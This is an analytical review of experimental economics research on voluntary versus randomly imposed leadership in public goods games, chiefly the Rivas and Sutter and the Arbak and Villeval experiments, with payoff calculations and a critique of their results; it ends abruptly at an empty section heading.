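# Voluntary versus imposed leadership in public goods and timing games

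## How the games work and what volunteering could change

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives tokens and divides them between a private account and a shared account. The shared account benefits all members equally, whether or not they contributed, and a player earns most by giving nothing while the others give. Economists use this laboratory game to study how much people cooperate when cooperating costs them money.

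In the basic version, all players decide at the same time. In the version with a leader, one player contributes first, and the others, called followers, see that contribution before choosing their own. The leader has no power to punish, reward or command anyone. An experimenter can impose a leader by drawing lots, or let players decide whether to go first, in which case whoever does is a voluntary leader.

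Few leaders outside the laboratory are chosen at random. Some volunteer, as when a celebrity gives publicly to a charity to draw in other donors, or a country adopts a strict climate policy before its neighbours do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether volunteers do better than leaders who have the role imposed on them. Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, found that groups gave more when leaders had chosen the role, but Xu, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game*, found that voluntary leadership did worst of the arrangements they compared.

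### The payoffs

Take four players with 20 tokens each. A token in the private account is worth one token to its owner. A token in the shared account pays 0.4 tokens to every player, whoever put it there. This 0.4 is the marginal return. If c₁ to c₄ are the four contributions, player i earns

20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back, a net cost of 0.6. This cost is the same whatever the other three players do, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. But each token given pays 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. If nobody gives, each player ends with 20. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 32. If three players give everything and one gives nothing, the one who gives nothing ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player who gives everything while the other three give nothing ends with 8. The dilemma exists whenever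 the marginal return is below 1, so that giving costs the giver something, and above 1/n in a group of n, so that giving raises the group's total.

Letting one player go first does not change the prediction for selfish players. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, reason backwards from the last move. Followers still lose 0.6 on every token they give, so they give nothing regardless of how much the leader gave, and a leader who foresees this gives nothing either.

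Most experiments repeat the game for ten rounds or more. Some keep the same groups throughout, so a leader can build a reputation and followers can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Others rematch players into new groups each round, which makes each round close to a single game. Rivas and Sutter used fixed groups, while Xu, Zhang and Zheng rematched theirs, partly to keep grievances and loyalties from earlier rounds from affecting behavior. The choice matters for volunteering because players in rematched groups can judge a leader only by what happens in the current round.

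### When it pays to go first

Leading can pay if followers respond. Suppose there are n players and the marginal return is m. One extra token from the leader costs the leader 1 − m. If each of the n − 1 followers reacts by adding r tokens, the shared account grows by a further (n − 1)r, of which the leader receives m(n − 1)r. The leader breaks even when the two amounts are equal:

r = (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

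With four players and a return of 0.4, this threshold is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. *Endogenous Leadership* (Arbak and Villeval, 2006), which reports another of the main experiments, used three players and a return of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 / 1.0, also 0.5. In both designs, a leader gains from contributing an extra token if followers add more than half a token each. Other parameters can give a very different threshold. With six players and a return of 0.2, it is 0.8.

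Followers gain more than the leader whenever they respond to the leader's extra contribution with a smaller one. In the four-player game, each follower gets 0.4 from the leader's extra token before contributing anything more. If all three followers then add half a token, each ends up 0.5 ahead, while the leader breaks even. If they each add a full token, all four players gain 0.6.

In fixed groups, the hurdle within a round may be lower than the formula suggests, because a generous start can also raise giving in later rounds. In rematched groups, the leader will probably not receive most of that later benefit.

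### Why followers respond

A selfish follower's r is zero, so leading by example can work only if some followers are not selfish. Researchers usually point to conditional cooperators, players who give more when others give more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr identified this type in 2001, when they found in an experiment that many people prefer to match what others contribute. Rivas and Sutter cite conditional cooperation and a general readiness to return kindness to explain why leaders' and followers' contributions reliably rise and fall together across experiments.

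Eisenkopf and Kölpin build a small model on this idea. Players give either everything or nothing, and they dislike unequal earnings. Some players, the conditional cooperators, dislike being ahead of others enough to give up the 0.6 they would gain by keeping a token, provided that enough others give too. Fear of free riders holds them back. Once a leader has visibly contributed, there is one fewer possible free rider. In a group of four, this raises by half the share of free riders that a conditional cooperator will tolerate among the remaining players.

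The required response of r = 0.5 assumes a leader who cares only about tokens. If the leader also minds falling behind, and feels each token of average shortfall against the followers as a loss of 0.8, the required response rises to 0.7. Two players with identical beliefs about their group can therefore differ over whether leading is worthwhile, which is one reason to expect that volunteers are not a random sample of players.

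### What imposed leaders achieve

The best benchmark for volunteers is how randomly chosen leaders behave. Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled the individual decisions from 14 experiments, all with such leaders and fixed groups. They excluded volunteers to keep self-selection out of the estimate.

Players in groups without a leader gave 37.9 per cent of their tokens on average, and players in groups with one gave 50.7 per cent. Eleven of the 14 experiments included both kinds of group, with 369 groups in total. Within those eleven, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 12.7 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. In a 20-token game, that is a little over two tokens per player per round. The effect varied widely between experiments. In one, contributions rose from 30 to 61 per cent of the endowment when there was a leader, while in three of the eleven they were lower with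 a leader.

Leaders gave 59.6 per cent of their tokens and followers 47.8 per cent, or about four-fifths as much. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, reports a ratio of about 79 per cent. The break-even calculation, however, uses the amount a follower adds when the leader gives one more token. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates of this amount lie between 0.68 and 0.71, above the break-even value of 0.5, which suggests that a leader who cares only about money should, on average, give.

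The estimate of 0.7 may overstate how much followers respond to a leader's extra token. In fixed groups, a leader who has seen generous followers in earlier rounds expects more of them and gives more, so part of the 0.7 may reflect groups that were cooperative anyway. The estimate also comes mostly from groups of three or four, and followers in larger groups tracked their leader less closely.

These averages give a rough illustration of earnings in the four-player game. If a leader gives 59.6 per cent of 20 tokens and the three followers each give 47.8 per cent, the leader earns 24.3 tokens and each follower earns 26.7. Players in a leaderless group who give 37.9 per cent each earn 24.5. Eisenkopf and Kölpin call the gap between leader and followers the "leader's curse", although Eichenseer finds that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader. Because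 followers earn more than the leader, a player who wants the group to have a leader still has good reason to prefer that someone else lead.

### Four ways in which volunteering could matter

When players choose whether to go first, the most obvious change is in who leads. If more generous people volunteer, voluntary leaders will give more than leaders drawn by lot. On its own, this selection effect doesn't change how followers respond to a given contribution. They react to 12 tokens from a volunteer exactly as they would to 12 tokens from an imposed leader, and they give more only because they see larger contributions. In the data, leaders' contributions should rise while the relation between leader and follower contributions stays the same.

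Followers may also care that the leader chose the role. An imposed leader had to go first, whereas a volunteer could have waited, so followers may take volunteering as evidence of goodwill or reward it for its own sake. The volunteering signal is the extra amount that followers give, at each level of leader contribution, because the leader chose to go first. Xu, Zhang and Zheng point out that volunteering can also count against the leader, because somebody who asks to go first and then gives little looks worse than somebody who was made to go first. If followers reason this way, the gap in follower contributions between voluntary and imposed leaders should be largest when leaders give a lot and could reverse when they give little.

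Arbak and Villeval point out that self-selection has a drawback, because a cooperative player who volunteers to lead is no longer among the followers. Suppose two players in a group of four are conditional cooperators. If the leader is drawn by lot, the three followers will include one and a half conditional cooperators on average. If one of the cooperators volunteers, the followers will include only one. Followers as a group then respond less to any given leader contribution, even though no individual has become less cooperative. This sorting effect should lower follower contributions at the same leader contribution, whereas the volunteering signal should raise them.

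The strength of the sorting effect depends on why people volunteer. Arbak and Villeval note that an opportunist may go first simply to exploit the followers' expected reaction. A selfish player who believes that r exceeds 0.5 has a motive to do this. When such players lead, the cooperators remain followers, and the sorting effect may vanish or even favour the leader.

Finally, a game with voluntary leaders can have a vacancy, a round in which nobody takes the role. The players then decide simultaneously, as they would in a game without the option to lead, but they know that everyone has declined. If that knowledge discourages them, they should give less than groups in a leaderless control game. In the three arrangements that Xu, Zhang and Zheng tested in which players could decline, about 40 per cent of rounds had no leader, and groups in those rounds did give less than groups in the ordinary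 leaderless game. However, groups with few cooperators are more likely to produce a vacancy, so some of the shortfall would exist even if the players drew no conclusion from it.

A comparison of group averages cannot separate these effects. The figures below are invented but fit the four-player game. With an imposed leader, half of the followers match the leader's contribution and the rest give nothing. Each of the other rows shows a different change in behaviour that produces the same group average.

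| | Leader gives | Average follower gives | Followers' share of leader's contribution | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed leader | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| Volunteer, selection effect only | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| Volunteer, signal only | 10 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 7.5 |
| Volunteer, selection and sorting | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 7.5 |

These cases have different implications, but an experimenter who reported only that volunteers raised the average from 6.25 to 7.5 could not tell them apart. In the last row, followers give what they gave before, and the whole gain comes from the leader's larger contribution. Vacancies can erase the gain. If 40 per cent of rounds have no leader and players in those rounds give 4.4 tokens on average, the overall average falls back to about 6.25. Voluntary leadership then appears to make no difference, even though it raised contributions in every round with a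 leader.

Leaders' contributions alone reveal selection. Comparing followers who saw the same contribution from a volunteer and from an imposed leader removes selection, but the remaining difference combines two effects: the volunteering signal minus the sorting effect. If there is no difference, it could be because neither effect exists or because both are sizeable and cancel out. To separate them, the experimenter also needs to measure how cooperative each follower is, preferably with a task that players complete before anyone volunteers.

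Volunteers tend to change from round to round, while many experiments with imposed leaders keep one person in the role throughout. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, contributions were 13 to 17 percentage points lower where the leader changed between rounds, and Eichenseer also finds that frequent changes make leadership less effective. Comparing rotating volunteers with an imposed leader who stays would therefore make volunteering look worse because of the turnover, so a fair test has to give both kinds of leader the same pattern of turns.

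## Rivas and Sutter: the same order of leaders, chosen and imposed

Rivas and Sutter recorded the order in which volunteers led one set of groups, then imposed that order on another set so that both kinds of leader had the same pattern of turns.

### How they copied the order

The participants were students in Jena, Germany, who played in fixed groups of four for 24 periods. Every player received 25 tokens per period, and the marginal return was 0.4.

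In the volunteer groups, any member could contribute during the first 60 seconds of a period. As soon as one did, the other three saw the contribution and then chose their own simultaneously. If nobody contributed in that time, all four chose simultaneously. After each period, players saw what every member had given, listed by member number, so they could track how each of the others behaved without learning who they were.

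Rivas and Sutter numbered the members of each group from 1 to 4, recorded who led in each period, and imposed the same sequence on a new group. If member 2 had volunteered in the first three periods and nobody had in the fourth, member 2 of the new group had to go first in the same three periods, and all its members decided simultaneously in the fourth. Both groups therefore had the same number of leaders, the same turnover and the same periods without a leader.

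Rivas and Sutter had 17 groups with voluntary leaders but only 14 with imposed leaders, because some participants failed to turn up. For the comparison without a leader, they reused data from 14 groups in an earlier experiment by Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), reported in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*.

Published descriptions of the volunteer groups differ on whether a group could have more than one leader at a time. Arbak and Villeval (2011), in *Voluntary leadership*, write that a group could have as many leaders as volunteers. Under the rules in Rivas and Sutter's 2008 working paper, the first member to contribute in a period became the only leader, and the other three had to follow. The copying procedure also requires each period to have one leader or none. Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2012), in *Who are the voluntary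 leaders?*, used a nearly identical 60-second rule with one leader per period and describe Rivas and Sutter's design as close to their own. Several members could therefore lead over the course of the experiment, but only one in any given period.

### What the groups contributed

Over the first 16 periods, players gave an average of 15.70 tokens in the volunteer groups, 8.74 in the imposed groups and 10.04 in the groups without a leader. The volunteer groups gave 80 per cent more than the imposed groups and 56 per cent more than the leaderless ones, and they had the highest average in every period. The three volunteer groups whose order of leaders was not copied cannot explain these gaps. Even if those three had given everything they had in every period, the other 14 would still have averaged 13.7 tokens.

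These averages come from the working paper. The later journal article, *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games* (Rivas and Sutter, 2011), also found significantly higher contributions with volunteers than with imposed leaders. Préget and colleagues report that contributions in the article were almost 80 per cent higher under voluntary leadership than under imposed leadership and about 50 per cent higher than with no leader, in line with the working paper's averages.

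Rivas and Sutter also ran a regression that controls for the decline in contributions over time and for whether a player was leading. Followers of volunteers gave 4.90 tokens more than players in leaderless groups (standard error 2.37), a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. Followers of imposed leaders gave 2.30 tokens less than players in leaderless groups (standard error 1.98), which could easily be due to chance. Imposed leaders gave 4.13 tokens more than their followers, and volunteers gave 3.14 tokens more than theirs. The difference of 0.99 tokens between these two gaps is not significant (standard error 1.05).

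The table below converts these estimates into contributions and earnings for an average period among the first 16.

| | Volunteer leader | Imposed leader | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gives | 18.1 | 11.9 | – |
| Each follower gives | 15.0 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Gap between leader and follower | 3.1 | 4.1 | – |
| Followers' share of leader's contribution | 0.83 | 0.65 | – |
| Leader earns | 32.1 | 27.2 | – |
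| Each follower earns | 35.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |

In the "No leader" column, the follower rows refer to all four players. A volunteer earned about one token more than a player in a leaderless group, but three tokens less than the volunteer's followers. An imposed leader earned nearly four tokens less than a player in a leaderless group, and the imposed leader's followers earned about the same as a player in a leaderless group. Even where leading worked well, it therefore raised the leader's earnings only slightly, and the followers got most of the benefit.

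Volunteer groups also gave more on average than groups with an imposed leader who could reward followers. In another set of 19 groups, Rivas and Sutter drew one member at random to lead throughout the first 16 periods and let that leader reward one follower with 10 tokens after each period. The reward cost the leader and each of the other followers 2 tokens. These groups gave 14.16 tokens on average, 1.5 less than the volunteer groups, though Rivas and Sutter report no test of this difference. Groups whose leader could exclude a follower from the next period gave more than both, with an average of 20.78 tokens.

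### Why the imposed groups gave so little

Part of the 80 per cent gap arises because the groups with imposed leaders did so badly. If randomly chosen leaders had had the average effect found in the experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, they would have raised contributions by about three tokens out of 25. In Rivas and Sutter's regression, the 95 per cent interval for followers of imposed leaders runs from roughly 6 tokens below the leaderless groups to 1.7 above them, so a benefit of the usual size is unlikely.

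This result is more surprising given the experiment that supplied the leaderless groups, in which Güth, Levati and colleagues found that leaders without special powers raised contributions. Rivas and Sutter compared those leaders' groups with their own reward groups and found that the power to reward added nothing significant. This suggests that groups with ordinary imposed leaders in the earlier experiment contributed much closer to the reward groups' 14.16 tokens than to 8.74, although with so few groups a non-significant difference can still be large. Volunteers would have had a much smaller advantage over leaders of that kind.

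Turnover is an obvious possible explanation, since Eisenkopf and Kölpin found much lower contributions where leaders changed between periods. But Güth, Levati and colleagues found no significant difference between leaders who kept the role and leaders who rotated. The copied order may have been worse than ordinary rotation because it had nothing to do with what was happening in the group. A volunteer whose followers give little can stay back next time and let someone else try, whereas an imposed leader has to go first again whenever their turn comes up on the list. The imposed players may also have found the order arbitrary. The working paper prints only the instructions for the groups with exclusion, so it is unclear what the experimenters told the imposed groups about where their order came from. With 14 groups, the result could also be due to an unlucky draw of uncooperative players.

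Rivas and Sutter themselves conclude that moving in sequence does not raise contributions by itself. They tested this in a second way, by having the leader contribute last. In 18 groups, a randomly chosen member saw what the other three had given before deciding. The others might have given more in the hope that this last player would match them, or less because they felt watched. On average, these groups gave 10.88 tokens, against 10.04 in the leaderless groups. The regression estimate for the first three contributors is 1.19 tokens above the leaderless level, with a standard error of 2.25. The last player gave 1.39 tokens less than the others, which is not significant either. (The regression table lists 45 groups, but the two arrangements had only 32 between them. The count seems to be a misprint carried over from the previous table, because the estimates reproduce the averages of the right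 groups.)

This result rules out a large benefit from merely splitting the decision into two stages. It provides little evidence about leading by example, since a player who goes last sets no example for anyone in that period. The players also had no choice about going last. *To lead or not to lead* (Haigner and Wakolbinger, 2010) let one randomly selected member of each group choose between contributing before the others and contributing after them. Only 5 of the 18 selected players chose to lead, and groups in which the player chose to go last did not cooperate less as a result.

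### How often players volunteered, and how they voted

The 17 volunteer groups had a leader in 264 of their first 272 periods, 16 per group. Eleven groups had a leader in all 16 periods, five had one in 15 and one had one in 13. The 11 groups that always had a leader contributed the most, followed by the five with a leader in 15 periods and then the one with a leader in 13.

Rivas and Sutter treat this pattern as further evidence for the value of voluntary leadership, but there are too few periods without a leader to explain it directly. If a group normally gives 16 tokens per player but gives nothing in its one period without a leader, its average over 16 periods falls by only one token. For the difference to be larger, the lack of a leader would also have to reduce contributions in later periods, or the groups that went without one would have to have been less cooperative to begin with.

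Préget and colleagues also found very low contributions when nobody led, 1.36 tokens out of 20. Most of those vacancies came late in the game, when contributions had already fallen, so it is unclear whether the lack of a leader lowered contributions or low contributions discouraged people from leading. Copying the order of leaders into imposed groups could in principle help, because members of those groups can't infer anything from a vacancy about each other's willingness to lead. But the volunteer groups had only eight vacancies, so any comparison would depend on very few periods.

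Before periods 17 and 21, players voted on whether to allow leadership for the next four periods. Leadership needed the support of all four members. In the volunteer groups, members could still volunteer if the vote passed, and everyone decided simultaneously if it failed. The first vote passed in 7 of the 17 volunteer groups and the second in 10.

Those figures understate how many individuals wanted to keep leadership, because one objector was enough to end it. If players voted independently and 80 per cent of them voted yes, only about 41 per cent of groups would be unanimous. Unanimous support was much rarer among groups whose leader contributed last, at two of 18 groups and then three. Of the groups whose leader could exclude a follower, 57 and then 64 per cent voted unanimously to keep leadership.

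Rivas and Sutter examined individual votes only in the groups with rewards or exclusion. In those groups, a player was 1.6 percentage points more likely to vote for a leader for each extra token the other members had given. Groups that were already cooperating therefore tended to keep their leaders, so comparing later contributions in groups with and without leaders would exaggerate the effect of leadership.

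The imposed groups did not vote, because Rivas and Sutter applied the volunteer groups' decisions and order of leaders to them. In periods 17 to 24, average contributions were 10.95 tokens in the volunteer groups, 4.12 in the imposed groups and 4.96 in the leaderless ones. The volunteer groups kept their advantage even though many of them had voted to go without a leader for some of this time. This suggests a lasting difference in how those groups cooperated, beyond their response to the leader in a given period.

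### What choosing the role added

Copying the order of leaders meant that the same member numbers led in the same periods, but different people held those numbers. If member 2 of a volunteer group led often because she was generous, member 2 of the imposed group led equally often because of his number, and he might be the least generous of the four. Volunteering also selects the moment, since people can lead in periods when they feel like giving and hold back when they don't. The comparison therefore includes the full selection effect, along with any effect of volunteering as a signal.

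According to Préget and colleagues, Rivas and Sutter offered both explanations in their 2011 article and added that volunteers may give more because they expect followers to respond to the signal. Préget and colleagues point out that the data cannot separate the two, because nobody knows what type of player each leader was.

The nearly equal gap between leaders and followers gives selection less support than it may seem to. Rivas and Sutter conclude from it that volunteering raised contributions without changing the relationship between what leaders and followers gave. But the estimate is imprecise, and the gap in the volunteer groups could be anywhere from about three tokens smaller than in the imposed groups to one token larger. Even exactly equal gaps would not establish that followers responded to volunteers and imposed leaders in the same way.

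If followers always give about four tokens less than their leader, they will give six tokens more when a volunteer gives six more than an imposed leader would. Selection alone then explains nearly all of the difference in followers' contributions. In the table, volunteers gave 6.2 tokens more than imposed leaders. If followers add only 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the leader, which is close to what Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate, the volunteers' followers should have given about 4.3 more. They actually gave 7.2 more, so something other than the leader's larger contribution would have to account for the remaining 2.9 tokens.

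That remainder could be an effect of volunteering as a signal, but it could also have built up over time because the groups were fixed. If volunteers started by contributing slightly more than imposed leaders, the difference could have kept growing even if followers never cared how the leader got the role. Comparing followers who saw the same contribution after the same history would help distinguish these explanations, but Rivas and Sutter do not report such a comparison.

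Rivas and Sutter also suggest a broader explanation, that people cooperate more when they have a say in how the group works. They cite an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players chose whether to play with rewards and punishments. Making this choice raised contributions regardless of how much players rewarded and punished. If the same happened here, followers in the volunteer groups may have given more because they too had been free to lead. They would then have been responding to the rules of the game rather than to the goodwill of a particular leader.

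Another experiment that Rivas and Sutter cite provides some evidence that selection is not the full explanation. Gächter and Renner assigned the leader's role to the most cooperative member in some groups, the least cooperative member in others and a random member in the rest, and found no difference in contributions. If having a generous leader were enough, the groups led by their most cooperative member should have done best. However, Préget and colleagues cite a later experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton in which groups did best when the leader was cooperatively inclined.

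The sorting effect was probably weak in Rivas and Sutter's groups. Only the first member to contribute became the leader, so anyone else who had been willing to lead remained a follower. In Préget and colleagues' version of the game, leaders took less than 10 seconds on average to contribute, so other willing members may just have been slower. A cooperative player could also lead in one period and follow in the next. Weak sorting would have made followers of volunteers look more responsive here than in an experiment where most of the cooperative members ended up leading. But Rivas and Sutter did not measure how cooperative each player was before the game began, so the size of this effect is unknown too.

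## Arbak and Villeval: why people volunteer, and why volunteers had no more influence

Rivas and Sutter could not tell which followers had also been willing to lead. Arbak and Villeval recorded this in their experiment. When several members of a group volunteered, only one became the leader, so the data include people who wanted to lead but had to follow someone else.

### The design

The participants were 141 students at engineering and business schools in Lyon, 72 women and 69 men. They played 30 periods in groups of three, and a computer drew new groups every period. Each player received 20 tokens per period, and the marginal return was 0.5.

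At the start of each period, each player privately decided whether to volunteer as leader. Volunteers also entered the amount they would contribute if they led. A lone volunteer became the leader. If there were two or three, the computer picked one at random, regardless of the amounts they had offered. The rejected volunteers then saw the leader's contribution and could change their own. Players who had not volunteered also saw the leader's contribution, but never learned whether anyone else had offered to lead. If nobody volunteered, all three players contributed simultaneously.

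The 30 periods fell into three blocks of ten. In three sessions, with 51 players, the middle block had imposed leaders drawn at random, and the first and last blocks used the basic voluntary game. In the other five sessions, with 90 players, blocks of the basic game alternated with blocks in which players received information about one another before deciding whether to volunteer. At the start of these sessions, each player could donate part of a €6 participation fee to a charity. The average donation was €1.04. In the information blocks, a yellow circle marked players who had donated more than their session's average and a grey circle marked everyone else. The screen also showed each player's gender.

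### How often players volunteered, and what it cost

In the basic game, players volunteered 25 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of groups had a leader. The volunteering rate fell from 33 per cent in periods 1 to 10 to 18 per cent in periods 21 to 30. The table shows averages per period for the basic game and for the block with imposed leaders.

| | Volunteer leader | Imposed leader | Nobody volunteered |
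|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gives | 11.8 | 9.7 | – |
| Each follower gives | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Followers' share of leader's contribution | 0.47 | 0.52 | – |
| Group total | 22.9 | 19.7 | 5.5 |
| Leader earns | 19.5 | 20.1 | – |
| Each follower earns | 25.8 | 24.7 | 20.8 |

In the last column, the follower rows refer to all three players.

With these payoffs, a leader ends up with more than the original 20 tokens only if the two followers together give more than the leader does. Together, the followers gave an average of 1.25 times the leader's contribution in the first ten periods, but only 0.75 times as much in the last ten. *Endogenous Leadership Selection and Influence* (Arbak and Villeval, 2006), an early draft of the study, reports that even in the early periods, leaders earned 1.3 tokens less than players in groups where nobody had volunteered. By the last block, the difference had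 grown to 2.1 tokens.

The real cost of volunteering was probably higher, because a player who does not volunteer may still get a leader. If each of the other two players volunteers at the average rate, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The average earnings in the table then imply that a player who does not volunteer can expect about 23 tokens, 3.5 more than a volunteer who leads.

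### What rejected volunteers did

A follower contributes too late to influence anyone else in that period, and because the groups changed every period, the contribution could hardly benefit the follower later either. A volunteer who offered a large amount only to get others to give should therefore give less after losing the draw and becoming a follower. An altruist should give roughly the same in either role. Arbak and Villeval expect people who lead for the sake of their image to give less as followers too, so we cannot tell from a lower contribution whether the volunteer's motive was strategy or image.

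Across the basic game and the information blocks, 242 volunteers lost the draw, about a quarter of the total. Of these 242, 41 per cent lowered their contribution, 22 per cent raised it and 37 per cent left it unchanged. Men cut theirs by 27 per cent on average, whereas women increased theirs by 15 per cent.

Rejected volunteers' revisions also depended on what the leader had given. If the leader had given less than they had offered, women cut their contribution by 4.9 tokens and men by 6.5. If the leader had given more, women raised theirs by 2.7 tokens and men lowered theirs by 0.4. In a regression controlling for the leader's contribution, men's revisions were 2.7 tokens lower than women's (standard error 0.96). For both sexes together, each extra token from the leader raised the revision by about half a token.

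Many of the cuts are therefore weak evidence of strategy. A conditional cooperator who has offered 15 tokens and then sees the leader give 8 will also give less. Women's revisions fit this pattern well, falling after a low contribution and rising after a high one. Much of the men's 6.5-token cut could have the same cause. Their failure to give more when the leader had given more is harder to explain this way, and is better evidence that some men valued the role for what it brought them.

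Rejected volunteers gave 10.2 tokens on average, which a purely selfish follower would not do. Arbak and Villeval compare this with an average of 2.9 tokens for players who had not volunteered, but that figure includes players in groups without a leader, where contributions were very low. The published averages and group counts imply that non-volunteers in groups with a leader gave about 4.4 tokens. Rejected volunteers thus gave more than twice as much as the other followers, a smaller difference than the original comparison suggests. Some of the difference may be inertia, since a rejected volunteer had already entered a contribution and could leave it unchanged.

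### Expected gain

The best evidence that volunteers hoped to profit from followers' responses is that people volunteered more when followers seemed responsive. Leaders were more likely to volunteer again if their followers had just given a lot. In the basic game, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points when the followers' combined contribution rose by an amount equal to the leader's own. Volunteering also became rarer as followers became less responsive over time.

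Each additional consecutive period without a leader lowered the chance that a player would volunteer next time by about 2.5 percentage points. Because the groups kept changing, players could not have been judging their current group in particular. They seem to have become more pessimistic about the participants as a whole, so the effect of having no leader in one group can carry over into later groups.

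Players also responded to the yellow and grey circles. In the information blocks, someone grouped with two below-average donors was 6.7 percentage points less likely to volunteer than someone grouped with one donor of each kind. Those who volunteered anyway offered less. Arbak and Villeval estimate the drop at 5 tokens using a Tobit model, which assumes that players at the limits of 0 or 20 tokens might have wanted to go beyond them, so the drop in tokens actually offered was smaller. Being grouped with two above-average donors did not significantly change either decision.

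These reactions show that volunteers cared about how others would respond, but a desire for money is only one possible reason. A conditional cooperator who is willing to give 15 tokens if others join in may also decline to lead a group that looks stingy, to avoid being exploited. Arbak and Villeval did not ask players what they expected followers to give, so they cannot compare the expected profit from leading with the expected profit from waiting.

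### Altruism

People who gave more to charity volunteered more often. In the sessions with imposed leaders, nobody ever saw anyone's donation, so players could not have donated to impress the others. In these sessions, players who volunteered in more than 35 per cent of periods had donated €1.14 on average, compared with €0.56 for those who volunteered in less than 15 per cent.

The link between giving to charity and volunteering was strong among women and almost absent among men. In the basic game, each extra euro donated raised a woman's chance of volunteering by five or six percentage points. Among players who had donated nothing, men were about ten points more likely to volunteer than women. These differences largely offset each other, so overall men volunteered 26 per cent of the time and women 23 per cent.

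The behaviour of rejected women also supports altruism as a motive. In the first three rounds, their contributions did not differ significantly from those of women who led, while rejected men gave significantly less than men who led. But altruism by itself does not explain why someone would go first. Arbak and Villeval point out that a selfless player may prefer to wait until the end and make sure the shared account has enough in it. An altruist has a reason to lead only with some hope of influencing the others, so altruism and the expectation of a response are hard to separate completely.

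A 60-question personality test at the end of the session, covering neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, did little to explain who volunteered. In the basic game, more open players were slightly more likely to volunteer and more agreeable players slightly less likely, but both effects were only marginally significant. The result for agreeableness fits poorly with an altruistic account of leadership, because the trait is meant to capture compassion and cooperativeness.

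### Social image

In the 2007 version, Arbak and Villeval wrote that some leaders expected a personal gain, "possibly of non-pecuniary nature". In the 2013 article, they identify this gain as a positive social image and attribute it mainly to men. Male volunteers kept offering large contributions even though leading lost them money, so Arbak and Villeval rule out a financial motive. They also rule out altruism, because these men gave less once they had lost the role, which leaves image as the remaining explanation.

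The argument depends on volunteers knowing that leading would lose them money. A man who overestimated his followers' contributions would behave the same way. The design also limited what anyone could gain in reputation, since players were anonymous and moved to a new group after each period. At the end of every period, each player saw what all three members had contributed. Someone who wanted to look generous could therefore have done so as a follower, although only the leader could be seen setting an example.

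A better test would vary whether others could see who had led, without changing how leading affects followers' contributions. Without such a test, image remains the least well supported of the three motives.

In the 2006 draft, Arbak and Villeval grouped players by how often they volunteered, how much they offered as leaders and how much they gave as followers. Only five of the 141 players closely resembled an opportunist. They offered 18.5 tokens on average as leaders, gave 1.5 as followers and had donated almost nothing to charity. Another 26 volunteered in 44 per cent of periods, offered 16.9 tokens and gave 8.5 as followers. The largest group, of 60, was close to average on all three measures, while 38 gave little in either role. The remaining 12 were not in any group, presumably because they never volunteered.

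Even the 26 frequent leaders gave about half as much when following as they offered when leading. This need not mean that they were selfish, since as followers they often faced leaders who gave less than they would have. (Préget and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring players' willingness to cooperate separately from their decisions to lead.)

### Volunteers against imposed leaders

Groups with a volunteer contributed 22.9 tokens in total, compared with 19.7 in groups with an imposed leader. The leaders account for about two tokens of this difference and the two followers together for one.

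The leaders' larger contributions reflect who volunteered. Players who volunteered often in the other blocks gave 13.2 tokens when the computer made them lead, about as much as frequent volunteers gave when they chose to lead. Players who rarely volunteered gave only 7.0 when they had to lead, and drawing leaders at random brings in more of them. In the imposed block, 24 per cent of leaders gave nothing, compared with 8 per cent of volunteers in the basic game.

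In their 2013 regression, Arbak and Villeval estimate that imposed leaders contributed 1.7 tokens less than voluntary leaders, but the difference is not significant (standard error 1.4). The regression controls for how often each player volunteered, which removes much of the selection effect that the comparison should measure. In the draft, which has no such control, imposed leaders gave 1.4 tokens less, a difference significant at the 10 per cent level.

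The advantage of volunteers disappears if the comparison includes groups without a leader. In the basic game, 56 per cent of groups had a leader, and the average total across all groups was about 15.3 tokens, 4.4 less than with imposed leaders. The gap would be wider if the comparison covered only periods 11 to 20, the only ones with imposed leaders, because contributions in the basic game started high and then declined. Arbak and Villeval conclude in the draft that if nobody volunteers, appointing any member is better than having no leader.

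The 2013 article reports that followers responded more strongly to imposed leaders. At the same leader contribution, followers of imposed leaders gave 1.84 tokens more in a Tobit model (standard error 1.02), a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model places followers' contributions in three bands: less than half of the leader's, at least half but less than the full amount, and the full amount or more. Followers of imposed leaders tended to be in higher bands (coefficient 0.313, standard error 0.092), a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. But Arbak and Villeval do not explain how they classified followers whose leader gave nothing. About a quarter of imposed leaders gave nothing, so this classification could affect the result.

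The 1.84-token difference also leaves out rejected volunteers, who have a separate term in the model and gave 5.3 tokens more than other followers. It therefore compares followers who chose not to lead in the voluntary game with everyone who was not drawn as leader in the imposed game. The draft's model has no separate term for rejected volunteers, and the difference there is only 0.68 tokens, with a standard error of 0.77.

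Simpler figures also suggest a small difference. The correlations and standard deviations in the draft imply that a follower added about 0.39 tokens for each extra token from a volunteer and 0.43 for each extra token from an imposed leader. Both figures are below the 0.5 needed for an extra token to pay for itself. The evidence that imposed leaders had more influence is fairly weak, especially since it comes from only three sessions, and there is even less evidence that volunteers had more.

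In Rivas and Sutter's experiment, by contrast, volunteers had much more generous followers. Arbak and Villeval suspect that the results differ because their own game allowed only one leader per group. But Rivas and Sutter's working paper describes the same limit, so a more plausible explanation is that Rivas and Sutter used fixed groups.

### How sorting could explain the result

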